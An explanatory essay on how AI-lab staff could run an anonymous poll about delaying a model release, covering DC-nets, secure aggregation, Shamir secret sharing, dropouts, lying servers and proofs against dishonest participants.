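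Designers of these protocols usually treat this as the limit of what they can promise. Vyas and Baier (2025), in *QADR*, a DC-net design for collecting sensor data, assume that at least two participants are honest and allow all the others to collude. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience* (2025) sets the same limit, since it allows any one of *K* users to collude with at most *K* − 3 others, for a total of *K* − 2 colluders. Both designs guarantee only that the colluders learn nothing beyond the subtotal, which may be all they want.

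A poll can be risky even if management has fewer than fourteen informers. Suppose eight of the 16 people on the roster are managers, or employees who would readily tell a manager how they answered, and all eight said no. Management then knows that the five yes answers came from the other eight, without anyone surrendering a mask or breaking a rule. From management's perspective, each of those eight has a 63% chance of having said yes, compared with 31% (5 in 16) for an outsider with no other information.

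A participant's anonymity depends on how many others keep their answers secret, which nobody can look up. Dissent, a DC-net system for large groups, publishes how many people take part in each round. Wolinsky, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2012) warn in *Dissent in Numbers* that this count gives only a rough idea of the size of the anonymity set. Users can't know how many of their peers are spies, and an attacker may break into an honest member's computer after the group has formed.

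It probably makes sense to leave managers off the roster. Participants who would tell management their answers don't help hide anyone else's answer from management, so the other eight would be just as well hidden without them, and would know how small their group really was. But the count would then cover fewer people, and management might find it easier to dismiss.

### Colleagues who don't exist

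Whoever controls the roster may be able to uncover an answer without informers. *Secure aggregation* is a family of protocols, related to DC-nets, that add up masked data from many devices. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes how a dishonest organiser can defeat it by inventing participants. If the organiser controls all but one of the participants in a round, it can make the fake ones send zeros, so the total is the victim's data. In a lab poll, the organiser could group one researcher with fifteen invented colleagues who all say no, and the total would be the researcher's answer even though the protocol worked correctly.

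*Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) says that for this attack to succeed, the organiser has to get the target to take part, keep every other honest person out and fill the remaining places with known answers. Its system makes the last step harder by limiting how many contributions each authenticated device can send. The paper also suggests publishing the settings of each collection in a log that anyone can inspect. *STAR* (2021) describes a system that reveals a user's report only if enough others send the same one, but doesn't try to prevent fake participants. The paper calls such attacks "an unavoidable consequence" of systems of this type and relies on outside identity checks to address them.

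Sixteen colleagues in one building can easily guard against invented participants by meeting in person to shuffle cards. In a remote poll of several hundred people who derive their masks from public keys, a plausible name and a key might be enough to add a fake participant. The organiser could also give each person a different roster, and so run hundreds of separate polls with one real participant in each.

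Dissent partly addresses this. It lists the public key of every member and server in a file and names the group by the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Participants who compare fingerprints through a channel the organiser doesn't control will notice if their lists differ. To find out whether everyone on the list is real, they would still need to check separately who works at the lab.

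Letting users switch groups allows a subtler version of the attack. Herbivore, an earlier system, divided its users into many small DC-nets and let them switch if somebody jammed theirs. In *Seeking Anonymity in an Internet Panopticon*, Feigenbaum and Ford (2013) explain how an attacker with many fake identities could jam every group except those in which all members but one were fake. A real user would keep switching until a group worked, and would be more likely to end up in one of those. For the same reason, staff should be suspicious of an organiser who keeps reporting technical failures and reshuffling them into new small groups.

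### Masks that turn up later

Even if participants never meant to collude, their masks might still be exposed after the poll because a manager pressures them, a court orders it or somebody searches a laptop. Chaum expected such court orders and saw some benefit in them. If someone used the network to send a threat, a court could make all the participants reveal their masks for that round and trace the sender. In a staff poll, the same procedure would identify the people who wanted to delay the release.

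Anyone who finds A's notes can uncover A's answer without help from B, C or D, because the notes contain all the masks they need to subtract from A's published output. If A has destroyed the notes, anyone trying to uncover the answer needs the other copy of every one of A's masks.

Deleting masks therefore protects people much as refusing to collude does. If A and B have both destroyed the mask they shared, an investigator with every other mask in the group can learn only the sum of their two answers. If ten of the sixteen researchers destroy their notes and the other six hand theirs over, nobody has a record of the masks the ten shared with each other, so an investigator can learn only the sum of their ten answers. Deleting doesn't protect a researcher if all fifteen colleagues keep their copies and an investigator can collect them all. Since nobody can check what a colleague has done at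 home, the participants might prefer to burn their slips together once they have all accepted the total.

Participants who derived their masks from public keys have to destroy their secret keys as well, or an investigator could use them to recompute the masks. Even destroying the keys won't help if somebody has stored the public keys and later breaks the cryptography. Vyas and Baier propose exchanging keys over quantum links between every pair of participants, though they admit the technology is not yet mature. For a poll, the pack of cards is enough.

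Someone under pressure could also try lying. Suppose a manager demands that A show the masks and prove that A said no. A's output was 4 and the real masks come to 3 modulo 5, so showing them would reveal that A said yes. But if A claims that the mask shared with B was 4 instead of 3, the masks come to 4 and A seems to have said no. If B has destroyed the other copy, nobody can refute this. If B still has a slip with a 3 on it, the manager can tell that one of them is lying.

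B could back A up by claiming that the mask was 4, but then B's own output would be consistent only with a yes. The public total includes two yes answers, so A can only get rid of one by shifting it to someone else, and B may not want it. Once the partners have destroyed their copies of the masks, people who truthfully say they voted no can't prove it either, so a manager who understands this has less reason to ask how people voted.

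Partners can make such lies impossible by signing each other's copies of the masks. Chaum suggested this to settle disputes, but noted that a colluder could then use the signatures to convince outsiders of who had sent a message. As a compromise, the partners could split each mask into two numbers that add up to it, and each sign only one.

Masks derived from public keys are harder to lie about, even without signatures, because the secret behind a mask has to match a key that everyone has seen. *PriFi* (Barman, Dacosta and colleagues, 2017) describes a DC-net for organisations' internal networks that relies on this to catch saboteurs. If the two holders of a mask disagree about it, both have to reveal the secret it came from and prove that they computed it correctly. If a poll's participants need to be able to deny their answers, unsigned numbers on paper are a better choice, though they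 make cheats harder to catch.

### Trusting one server out of several

With hundreds of people, a complete graph requires too many masks to be practical. For large groups, Chaum proposed that the participants pick a small core of members who are unlikely to *all* collude, perhaps because their interests conflict. Everybody then shares a mask with each member of the core, which requires fewer masks overall. Dissent and PriFi replace the core with a few servers, which PriFi calls guards.

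With three servers, a poll of the sixteen researchers would work like this:

1. Each researcher agrees on one mask with each server, which makes 48 masks in all.
2. Each researcher adds their three masks to their answer and publishes the result.
3. Each server adds up its sixteen masks and publishes the sum with a minus sign.
4. Anyone can add up the nineteen published numbers. The masks cancel and the count remains.

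Dissent and PriFi use XOR and carry messages instead of counting answers, but Waidner's result covers the additive version too.

In the key graph, each researcher has a line to each of the three servers and none to any other researcher. If two servers collude with management, erasing them from the graph still leaves all the researchers connected through the third. The colluders can remove two masks from each output but not the last one. If all three servers collude, no lines are left, and they can read every answer.

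Wolinsky, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues call this arrangement *anytrust* in *Scalable Anonymous Group Communication in the Anytrust Model*. Participants have to believe that at least one server is honest, but they don't have to know which. An honest server must also destroy its masks as required, because it could later hand over any it kept.

With three servers, this design needs 3,000 masks for a staff of a thousand, compared with 499,500 in a complete graph. Dissent's prototype handled more than 5,000 participants, while earlier DC-net systems had managed only about 40 to 50. But in a complete graph of sixteen people, fifteen have to conspire to expose one, whereas in this design the three server operators can together expose everyone. Even honest servers don't protect against informers or invented colleagues, whose answers can still be subtracted from the total. A small group that can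 meet in person is probably better off without servers.

### Who could run the servers?

Wolinsky and colleagues imagined that several commercial or non-profit organisations would run Dissent servers, funded by fees or donations. Barman and colleagues suggested using independent third parties or companies that sell privacy as a service, preferably in different jurisdictions so that no single government could coerce them all. Neither group had AI companies in mind, and no organisation is known to offer such a service to lab staff.

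A university cryptography group, a digital rights charity, a trade union or a law firm that represents employees could plausibly run the server. METR understands the subject better than any of these, but it depends on the labs for access to their models and documents. Some staff might also hesitate to use a METR server because OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it fired partly concerned contact with METR.

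The lab could run one of the servers itself, which might make management more willing to believe the result. This would do no harm as long as another server was honest. In PriFi, the organisation's own equipment collects all the outputs and checks people against the roster, but the participants' anonymity doesn't depend on its honesty. However, if the lab alone controlled the roster, it could add fake staff, so the real staff would need to check the list themselves.

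Three operators are also less independent than they look if one court can order all of them to hand over their masks, or if they all rent machines from the same cloud company, particularly one that has invested in the lab. Feigenbaum and Ford mention three to five servers as typical, and say that whoever creates a Dissent group chooses both the servers and the admission rules. If management created the poll, it could pick every server, so staff should insist on choosing at least one.

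They could also recruit the operators from among themselves. Wolinsky and colleagues allow some participants to double as servers, and consider ten servers workable if they are diverse enough. A lab with a thousand researchers could ask ten well-known people from different teams, including some known sceptics of management and some known loyalists. Each extra server makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but also that one fails. If one Dissent server goes offline, the system stops until it returns or somebody sets up a new group without it. Any of the ten operators could therefore block the poll, but all ten would have to work together to uncover an answer.

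## What happens when someone drops out?

The masks in a DC-net cancel only if every participant publishes a masked output. In the four-person example, suppose D sets up masks with the others but goes home without publishing. The outputs of A, B and C are 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 9, or 4 modulo 5. This total must be wrong, because three people can't have given four yes answers.

Two of the three said yes. The other 2 is left over from the masks they shared with D, since 4 + 0 + 3 = 7, which is 2 modulo 5. Masks are random, so the leftover was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 4, and the sum gives no information about the answers. If the leftover had been 4, the group would have seen a believable total of 1, and the missing output would have been their only reason not to trust it.

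One absence therefore voids the poll, whether D's battery died or D wanted the poll to fail. Large groups are much more likely to lose a poll this way. If each participant has an independent 1% chance of disappearing between setting up masks and publishing, a group of sixteen gets a result 85% of the time, but a group of five hundred gets one less than 1% of the time.

### Revealing the missing masks

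The obvious repair is for A, B and C to announce the masks they shared with D, which were 4, 0 and 3. Subtracting these from 9 leaves 2, the correct total for the three of them. This seems harmless because D hasn't published anything.

Then D's output of 3 arrives late, because the email was stuck in an outbox. D calculated it by subtracting 4, 0 and 3 from the true answer, and everybody now knows those numbers. Adding them back gives 3 + 7 = 10, or 0 modulo 5, so D said no. Bonawitz and colleagues pointed out this flaw in a 2016 paper. Whoever collects the outputs can also exploit it by pretending that D's output never came.

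*Dining Cryptographers Revisited* (Golle and Juels, 2004) describes an earlier, more sophisticated version of the repair. Participants split their secret keys among the group in advance, so that a large enough part of the group can rebuild a missing person's masks in one extra round. But the paper's definition of privacy doesn't allow the attacker to have the target's masks rebuilt in the round under attack, as happens to D here.

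Golle and Juels also explained why recovery needs an extra round. If anyone could compute a total from the published outputs regardless of who had taken part, an attacker could compute it once with D's output and once without, and the difference would be D's answer. A safe repair must ensure that only one of those totals can be computed.

### Starting again

The group could instead rerun the poll without D. In older DC-nets, as Wolinsky and colleagues describe them, everyone else recomputes their output without the mask they shared with the missing member. In the example, A would now publish 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, or 0 modulo 5. A's first output was 4, so anyone who compares the two learns that A's mask with D was 4. B and C reveal their masks with D in the same way, so D's late output would again reveal D's answer.

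Each attempt therefore needs fresh masks. Pairs who draw cards can easily prepare a few spare numbers at the same meeting. Even with fresh masks, D's answer can leak if D's first output arrives after the rerun and completes the first round. The group then has a total of 2 for four people and 2 for three people, which again shows that D said no. Among the sixteen researchers, a total of five for everyone and four for the fifteen who reran the poll would show that the absentee said yes, assuming nobody changed their mind.

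It is safer to wait until D is available and rerun the poll with the full roster, so that both totals cover the same people. A group in one room can avoid the problem. Everyone writes their output on a slip and puts it face down, and nobody turns a slip over until all sixteen are on the table. If one is missing, they shred the rest. Nobody has published anything, so no late output can complete the failed round.

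Reruns also let a few people block a poll. Wolinsky and colleagues note that an attacker who controls several members can take them offline one at a time, forcing a restart each time. Five researchers who disliked the poll could waste five rounds this way, though their colleagues would see who was missing.

If the group reruns the poll without each absentee, the anonymity set shrinks every time. Somebody might knock people offline to isolate one of the rest. Dissent's servers guard against this by refusing to complete a round unless participation reaches a set fraction of the previous round's. With a fraction of 90%, however, sixteen people could still become fifteen, then fourteen, then thirteen. The group should probably set the minimum as a share of the original roster, and do so before anyone publishes.

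### A second mask for everyone

Restarting wasn't an option for Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. They wanted totals from hundreds or thousands of phones, some of which would always lose their connection. Their solution was to have each participant add a second mask that isn't shared with a partner. In the example, the private masks might be 2, 1, 3 and 4:

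| Participant | Output with shared masks only | Private mask | New output (modulo 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 2 (late) |

D misses the deadline. The published outputs of A, B and C add up to 5, or 0 modulo 5. To get the count, the group subtracts the private masks of A, B and C (2 + 1 + 3 = 6) and the masks they shared with D (which total 7). That gives 0 − 13 = −13, which is 2 modulo 5.

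When D's output of 2 arrives, anyone can still remove the shared masks and get 2 + 7 = 9, or 4 modulo 5. But the 4 is D's answer plus D's private mask, which nobody has revealed. It is equally likely to be a no with a mask of 4 or a yes with a mask of 3.

The group now needs A's private mask to finish the calculation, so A could ruin the poll by leaving after publishing. Each participant therefore splits the necessary secrets among the others in advance, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose A wants to split the secret number 1 so that any two of the four participants can recover it. A picks a random slope, say 2, and takes the line 1 + 2*x* modulo 5. At *x* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 the line has the values 3, 0, 2 and 4, which are the shares for A, B, C and D.

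Two points determine a line, and the secret is the line's value at *x* = 0. B holds 0 at point 2 and C holds 2 at point 3, so together they can work out that the slope is 2. Going back two steps from B's point gives 0 − 4 = −4, which is 1 modulo 5. B's share alone reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits that share with exactly one slope. A higher threshold needs a curve instead of a line, so that any *t* shares recover the secret but *t* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

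Each person splits two secrets this way, their private mask and the secret key used to derive all their shared masks. The others may reveal shares of only one of the two, because anyone who had both could read that person's answer. They reveal shares of the private mask if the person's output arrived, and shares of the key if it didn't.

A single server passes the messages along and adds up the result. In outline, the 2017 protocol has five rounds:

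1. Each participant publishes two public keys, one for making masks and one for receiving encrypted messages.
2. Each participant chooses a private mask, splits it and the secret key behind the shared masks into shares, and sends every colleague one encrypted share of each.
3. Each participant publishes their masked output, using shared masks only with colleagues who completed round 2.
4. The server announces whose outputs arrived, and the participants check that they have all received the same list.
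5. The participants hand over the appropriate shares, and the server rebuilds the masks and removes them.

Someone who leaves before finishing round 2 doesn't disrupt the count, because nobody uses a mask shared with them. If they leave after publishing, their answers are still counted, as long as enough others stay to the end.

Ács and Castelluccia had already used a second mask for electricity meters in 2011, as Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge, but their recovery failed if another participant left while it was under way. Golle and Juels had also shown how to rebuild missing masks, though they didn't solve the problem of late outputs. Bonawitz and colleagues' statement that all previous DC-nets had to restart after a single dropout is therefore too broad.

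### A server that lies about who is missing

Participants who send their outputs to a server depend on it to tell them who has dropped out. Suppose any eight of the sixteen researchers can combine their shares to recover a secret. The server has A's output, but tells eight people that it arrived and the other eight that it didn't. Each person follows the rule and reveals only one kind of share, but the server gets eight shares of A's private mask and eight of A's key, which is enough to read A's answer. If the threshold were nine, the server would need nine of each kind, or eighteen in all, but the sixteen people reveal only one share each.

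Even then, the server could learn too much by sending everyone a different list. Each list has to name at least nine people who published, so the server can claim that up to seven are absent. Sixteen lists allow 112 such claims, enough to report each of twelve people missing nine times. The server could then rebuild the keys of those twelve, remove every mask they share with the remaining four, and learn the total for just those four.

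The check in round 4 prevents this. Participants sign the list they received and reveal no shares until they have seen at least nine signatures on the same list. Two different lists would need eighteen signatures in total, but sixteen honest people signing once each produce only sixteen.

The 2016 version by Bonawitz and colleagues had no such check, so it needed a threshold of two-thirds of the group against a lying server, or four-fifths if the server could also see some participants' secrets. For sixteen people, those thresholds are eleven and thirteen. The check lowers them to nine and eleven, so the poll can survive two more absences in either case. The signatures help only if participants have a reliable list of each other's keys, because otherwise the server could invent colleagues and sign for them.

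The check doesn't stop an organiser who runs the server from giving everyone the same false list of dropouts. If the threshold is eleven, the organiser can claim that five of the sixteen people dropped out and leave their answers out of the count. Those answers stay secret, but an organiser who correctly guessed which five people would say yes could turn five yeses out of sixteen into zero out of eleven. The researchers can prevent this by posting their outputs on a board they can all see. They should also publish the number of answers in the total, so that nobody mistakes an absence for a no.

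### How high should the threshold be?

A low threshold, *t*, allows more people to drop out, but it also allows fewer colluders to uncover an answer. Any *t* participants who pool their shares can recover both of a colleague's secrets, even if nobody has dropped out. A lying server needs fewer informers than that, because it can trick honest people into supplying some of the shares. Informers can sign two conflicting lists and hand over both kinds of share, so with *n* participants and *c* informers the server can collect *n* + *c* shares about one person. It needs *t* of each kind to recover both secrets, so Bonawitz and colleagues require 2*t* to be greater than *n* + *c*.

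For sixteen participants, this gives:

| Threshold | Absences the poll survives | Participants who could expose a colleague by pooling shares | Informers a lying server would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 11 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 13 | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 14 |

Each additional absence the poll is designed to tolerate reduces the number of informers a lying server needs to expose someone by two. In a plain DC-net where every pair shares a mask, exposing one person requires all fifteen colleagues to inform, but the poll fails if anyone is absent.

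A threshold of nine looks reckless for a poll about delaying a release, since a dishonest organiser with two informers could read anyone's answer. Thirteen seems more sensible, because sixteen people who have agreed to take part are much less likely to drop out than sixteen phones.

### What recovery costs

Bonawitz and colleagues give a formula for how much data each participant sends and receives. With 256-bit keys and shares, it comes to 256 × (7*n* − 4) bits plus the masked answer, where *n* is the number of participants. That is about 3.5 kilobytes for sixteen people, including five bits for the masked answer, and about 112 kilobytes for five hundred, which is less than a typical photograph. These figures leave out the signatures and the consistency check, which add little.

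Computing time shouldn't be a problem either. In tests with 500 simulated participants, each contributing a list of 100,000 numbers, the server took 2 seconds if nobody dropped out, 62 seconds if 10% did and 143 seconds if 30% did. Dropouts slow the server down because it has to recreate the masks between each missing participant and everyone who stayed. Almost all the time went into generating masks for the long lists, so a poll with one number per person would take only a small fraction of that time.

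Later research has mostly made these protocols more efficient for large groups and long lists. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (2020) makes each participant's computation and communication grow far more slowly than the group. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) describes several other successors, including FastSecAgg, which uses a faster form of secret sharing. *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) removes the central server and has participants send shares of their keys to one another, which might suit staff who don't want a central organiser.

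*SoK* (2026), a survey of private machine learning, covers newer designs that don't need the second mask. These designs encrypt numbers in a way that lets people add them without decrypting them. Participants split an encrypted zero among themselves during setup and use it in place of any missing input.

### Sharing the answers themselves

A poll could also skip the masks and apply Shamir's method directly to the answers. Bonawitz and colleagues rejected this approach for phones because each share is as long as the data, which may run to millions of numbers. A poll answer is a single digit, so its shares would be short. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) argues that masking is wasteful for short inputs and proposes adding up shares in small groups instead.

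In the four-person example, each participant splits their answer into four shares, again with a threshold of two. They keep one share and privately give one to each of the other three people. Everyone then adds up the shares they hold.

| Shares of | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Held by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer (1) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B's answer (0) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C's answer (1) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
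| D's answer (0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum (modulo 5) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Adding up four lines gives another line, and its value at *x* = 0 is the sum of the four answers. Suppose D leaves after handing out shares. A and B publish 0 and 3, so the slope is 3, and going back one step from A's point to *x* = 0 gives −3, which is 2 modulo 5. This is the correct count, including D's answer.

Computing two totals is still dangerous. If D had given shares to only some colleagues, the group would have to agree whether to include D before anyone published a sum. Anyone who published one sum with D's share and another without it would reveal that share, and enough such shares would reveal D's answer. As in secure aggregation, if any thirteen of the sixteen people can recover the total, any thirteen can also pool their shares and read everyone's answers.

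### Sixteen people or five hundred?

If sixteen researchers can meet, they can put their outputs face down and start again with fresh masks if someone leaves. Restarting takes only a little time, so they don't need any of these mechanisms.

If the sixteen work in different cities and have several days to respond, somebody will quite likely forget. Sharing the answers directly, with a threshold of about thirteen, is probably the simplest method that still works when a few people don't respond. Seventeen still works as the modulus because it is prime, but a curve with a threshold of thirteen needs a small computer program. If people send the shares through an encrypted chat, the secrecy is only computational, as it is with masks.

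Anyone running a poll of 500 people has to expect some to drop out. In the 2017 protocol, a threshold of 334 would let the poll finish even if 166 people dropped out. It would also protect everyone else's answers if the server lied and had 166 informers among the participants. Flower, a software framework for training AI models across many devices, includes several secure aggregation protocols with adjustable tolerance for dropouts, but somebody would have to adapt them to a staff poll. At least 334 people would also have to be available for the final round, which is a lot to ask of busy staff even if their computers do the work.

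A DC-net is easier for participants if they share masks only with a few independent servers, because each person can publish one output and then leave. After the deadline, the servers agree on whose outputs arrived and remove only those people's masks, so an absence doesn't affect anyone else's output. Feigenbaum and Ford explain that nobody can decode an output unless all the servers agree on the same list. A late output stays hidden as long as one honest server refuses to publish a second sum for a different list. This is probably the better choice for five hundred people if staff can find suitable operators for the servers. Otherwise, secure aggregation lets staff rely on one another instead.

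## Can a dishonest participant change or spoil the count?

When a participant drops out, the others can see that a number is missing. A participant who publishes a false number on time can do more harm, because the others may not notice.

The four people in the example answered 1, 0, 1 and 0, published 4, 4, 1 and 3, and got a total of 2. B's masks come to 4, so B publishes 4 to say no. B could just as easily publish something else:

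| What B does | B publishes | Total (modulo 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Says no honestly | 4 | 2 |
| Publishes a random number | 2, for example | 0 |
| Enters two yes answers | 1 | 4 |
| Enters −1 | 3 | 1 |

Publishing an invalid output is usually called disruption. A random number destroys the result, since the total is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. The sixteen researchers could usually detect this by choosing a larger modulus. With a modulus of 17, every total is a possible count, but with a modulus of 1,000, only 17 totals are, so a random output would give an impossible total about 98% of the time. The group would know that somebody had spoiled the poll, but not who, and the same person could spoil the rerun.

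A larger modulus doesn't stop someone from adding a few extra yes answers. A researcher who wants to delay the release could enter 5 instead of 1 and raise the count from five yes answers to nine, a majority.

Entering −1 is probably the most worrying attack in a poll about safety, because it silently cancels a colleague's concern. In the example, A and C both said yes but see a total of 1, so each concludes that nobody else is worried. They would discover the fraud only by telling each other how they answered. If only A had said yes, the total would have been 0, and A would have known that the count was false but couldn't have said so without giving up anonymity.

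Nobody can spot the −1 in the published numbers, because the masks make a 3 from B as plausible as a 4. Proving that the 3 was false would require B's combined mask, which would also have revealed an honest answer. Golle and Juels likewise point out that the privacy guarantee itself prevents anyone from tracing who jammed a message.

### The advantage of going last

Cheats can do more damage if they know the count in advance. Suppose D waits until the others have published 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 9, or 4 modulo 5. Adding D's own masks, which come to 3, gives 7, or 2 modulo 5. D now knows before anyone else that the other three gave two yes answers.

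D could choose an answer to suit that total. D could also enter −2, which would bring the count to 0 with no risk of an impossible result. Or D could leave, and the others would have no count. McCorry, Shahandashti and Hao (2017), in *A Smart Contract for Boardroom Voting with Maximum Voter Privacy*, call changing an answer the "adaptive" problem and leaving the "abortive" one. They add that several people who have not yet published can pool what they know to work out a partial count of the answers already submitted.

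To prevent participants from changing their answers, everyone should commit to an output before anyone reveals one. Chaum suggested that participants first publish a one-way function of their outputs, a fingerprint that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. They reveal the outputs only once everyone has published a fingerprint, and anyone can check that each output matches its fingerprint. In a poll with only seventeen possible outputs, a colleague could compute all seventeen fingerprints and see which one matches. Participants should therefore attach a long random number to the output before computing the fingerprint, and reveal the number along with the output.

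Even so, D can wait for the others to reveal their outputs, work out the total and then refuse to reveal D's output. D can no longer change the total, but can prevent everyone else from learning it. Sixteen people with face-down slips on a table hardly have this problem, because a colleague can turn over D's slip.

Online, the group needs another way to finish. Khader, Smyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Fair and Robust Voting System by Broadcast*, added a recovery round to a voting protocol so that the remaining voters could still get a result. McCorry and colleagues object that this round needs every remaining voter to take part, so it fails if one more leaves. They prefer to take a deposit from each voter and keep it if that voter never votes. Lab staff would see who had refused to reveal an output, which would probably deter people more than losing a few dollars, though D could blame a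 broken laptop. Protocols that tolerate dropouts remove most of the problem, because the others can finish without D.

### Setting traps

Committing doesn't stop B from committing to a −1. Chaum's proposal for catching disrupters was to set traps for them. It was for a DC-net that carries messages, in which participants anonymously reserve numbered slots and then each send a message in their own. A disrupter jams the network by adding noise to other people's slots. A trap works as follows:

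1. A participant publishes an encrypted note that identifies a slot and contains a random, meaningless message.
2. The participant reserves that slot and sends the meaningless message in it.
3. If the message comes out damaged, the participant publishes the key to the note, which proves that the slot was a trap.
4. Everyone reveals their masks for that slot. This exposes no real message, because the slot never held one.

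If the disrupter reveals the true masks, they won't match the disrupter's output. If the disrupter lies about a mask, the partner who shares it will give a different value. The rest of the group can't tell which of the two is lying, but the honest partner knows and should refuse to share masks with the disrupter again. Each sprung trap therefore removes either a participant or at least one line from the key graph. A disrupter who keeps going eventually has nobody left to share masks with. If the masks were signed, the group could identify the liar immediately.

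Golle and Juels point out that a trap catches a disrupter only if the disrupter hits it, so reliable detection takes many traps. Each trap is also guaranteed to identify only one culprit. Michael Waidner and Birgit Pfitzmann had already found that an attacker could use the original scheme to strip honest participants of their anonymity. Golle and Juels thought that imperfect detection might be good enough where people's identities are reliable and cheating carries a high penalty. Both conditions probably hold among colleagues at a lab.

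Traps don't suit a poll, however. In Chaum's system, only the owner of a slot knows that it is a trap. In a poll, everyone answers in the same round, so everyone, including the cheat, has to know which round is real. The group can't investigate the real round afterwards either, because revealing the masks would reveal all the answers.

A poll could still borrow a related idea from Chaum, who had every participant make exactly one reservation each time, whether or not they had anything to send, so that a wrong number of reservations would show that somebody had interfered. The sixteen could run one count for yes and another for no, with each person entering a 1 in one and a 0 in the other. The two totals must then add up to 16. If B enters −1 in the yes count and 1 in the no count, they add up to 15, and everyone knows that something is wrong.

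This check needs only a second set of masks, but it can't identify the cheat, and a careful cheat can evade it. If B enters −1 in the yes count and 2 in the no count, the result changes from five yes and eleven no to four yes and twelve no, which still adds up to 16. Franck (2014), in *Dining Cryptographers with 0.924 Verifiable Collision Resolution*, warns of a similar trick in a DC-net that checks several rounds together. A participant can hide a false entry in one round by putting its opposite in another, so each round needs its own check.

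### Proving that a hidden answer is 0 or 1

B needs to show that the hidden answer is 0 or 1 without revealing which. B can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

A simple example is proving that you know a secret number. Suppose B has published *g*^*b*, as in Diffie–Hellman key exchange, and wants to prove knowledge of *b*:

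1. B picks a random number *w* and publishes *g*^*w*.
2. Somebody else picks a random challenge, *e*.
3. B replies with *s* = *w* + *eb*.
4. Anyone can check that *g*^*s* equals *g*^*w* × (*g*^*b*)^*e*.

The reply doesn't reveal *b*, because the random *w* hides it. Someone who doesn't know *b* can pass the test only by knowing the challenge in advance, which lets them pick *s* first and then calculate a number for step 1 that satisfies the check.

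In 1994 Ronald Cramer, Ivan Damgård and Berry Schoenmakers published a way to turn this loophole into an either/or proof. B gives two proofs side by side, one for "my answer is 0" and one for "my answer is 1". B may choose the two challenges, provided they add up to the number the challenger picks. B therefore fixes the challenge for the false statement in advance, fakes that proof, and must use whatever challenge is left for the true one. Both proofs pass the check, and nobody else can tell which one B faked. If B entered −1, both statements are false, but B can fake only one of the proofs.

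B can compute the challenge without anyone else having to issue it, as a fingerprint of the statement and the numbers from step 1. B can't predict this fingerprint before choosing those numbers.

Golle and Juels brought such proofs to DC-nets in 2004. A proof needs a mathematical link between the masks and the participants' public keys, and an ordinary pseudorandom generator destroys that link. Golle and Juels instead used a bilinear map, which lets each pair of participants derive any number of fresh masks from one set of keys while keeping the link intact. Participants send messages in randomly chosen slots. Each participant proves that only one slot contains their message and that every other slot contains a correct mask with nothing added.

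Anyone, including outsiders, can check the proofs. Since participants sign what they publish, a failed proof can be traced to the person who published it. If most participants are honest, they can then rebuild the masks that the cheat should have used and finish in one more round. Each participant's computation grows in proportion to the size of the group, and the work of checking everyone's proofs grows with the square of that size. Golle and Juels considered this reasonable for "some dozens of players", so sixteen researchers could manage it easily.

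They also offered a less demanding version for long messages, in which participants reveal half of their masks for inspection. Someone with *k* false masks escapes detection with probability 2^−*k*. That is tolerable in a system with many slots, where a few damaged ones do little harm. In a poll, however, a single false number can spoil the count, and it would go undetected half the time.

### Checking before counting

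Corrigan-Gibbs, Wolinsky and Ford (2012), in *Proactively Accountable Anonymous Messaging in Verdict*, built what they believe was the first working system of this kind. Verdict uses a few independent servers, as Dissent does. Each slot has an anonymous owner with a secret key. Participants attach to every output a proof that they either added nothing or hold the owner's key. Before combining the outputs, the servers can check these proofs, reject any output whose proof fails, and see who sent it.

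Verdict's proofs make it much slower than an ordinary DC-net. The fastest of its three versions encrypted about 20 kilobytes a second, compared with 600 for a system using XOR. A round took about one second with 100 participants and ten seconds with 1,000. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues therefore built a hybrid that runs an ordinary DC-net until somebody disrupts it, then switches to proofs. In a group of 1,000, the hybrid cut the time to find a disrupter from 20 minutes to 26 seconds.

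The hybrid would be a mistake in a poll because nobody would know when to switch. People can see when a message has been damaged, but a false count of four looks as plausible as a true count of five. The setting that Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues call lazy verification has the same problem, because the servers check the proofs only after a message arrives corrupted. A poll has to check every proof every time, which takes seconds at most when each person gives one short answer.

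Verdict and the design by Golle and Juels let the sender put anything in the message. A poll would need a different proof, one that limits each answer to 0 or 1. The secrecy of the answers would also be only computational, because the masks depend on public keys.

### Keeping the secrecy unconditional

The participants don't have to choose between proofs and unconditional secrecy. Franck and van de Graaf (2014), in *Dining Cryptographers are Practical*, let each pair draw a random mask *K* as before, along with a second random number *r*. From these they compute

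*c* = *g*^*K* × *h*^*r*,

where *g* and *h* are public numbers, and nobody knows which power of *g* equals *h*. This is a Pedersen commitment, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen. Every possible mask fits *c* with some value of *r*, so even someone with unlimited computing power can't work out the mask from *c*. But the partners can't later pretend that they drew a different mask, because they would have to solve the same kind of hard problem that protects Diffie–Hellman keys.

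The two partners sign each other's commitments. Along with the masked output, B publishes the product of all B's commitments, which is a commitment to B's combined mask. Since the masks cancel across the group, everyone's combined commitments must multiply to 1. If they don't, each participant publishes their separate commitments and their partners' signatures, so the group can see whose commitments don't match and identify the cheater without revealing any masks.

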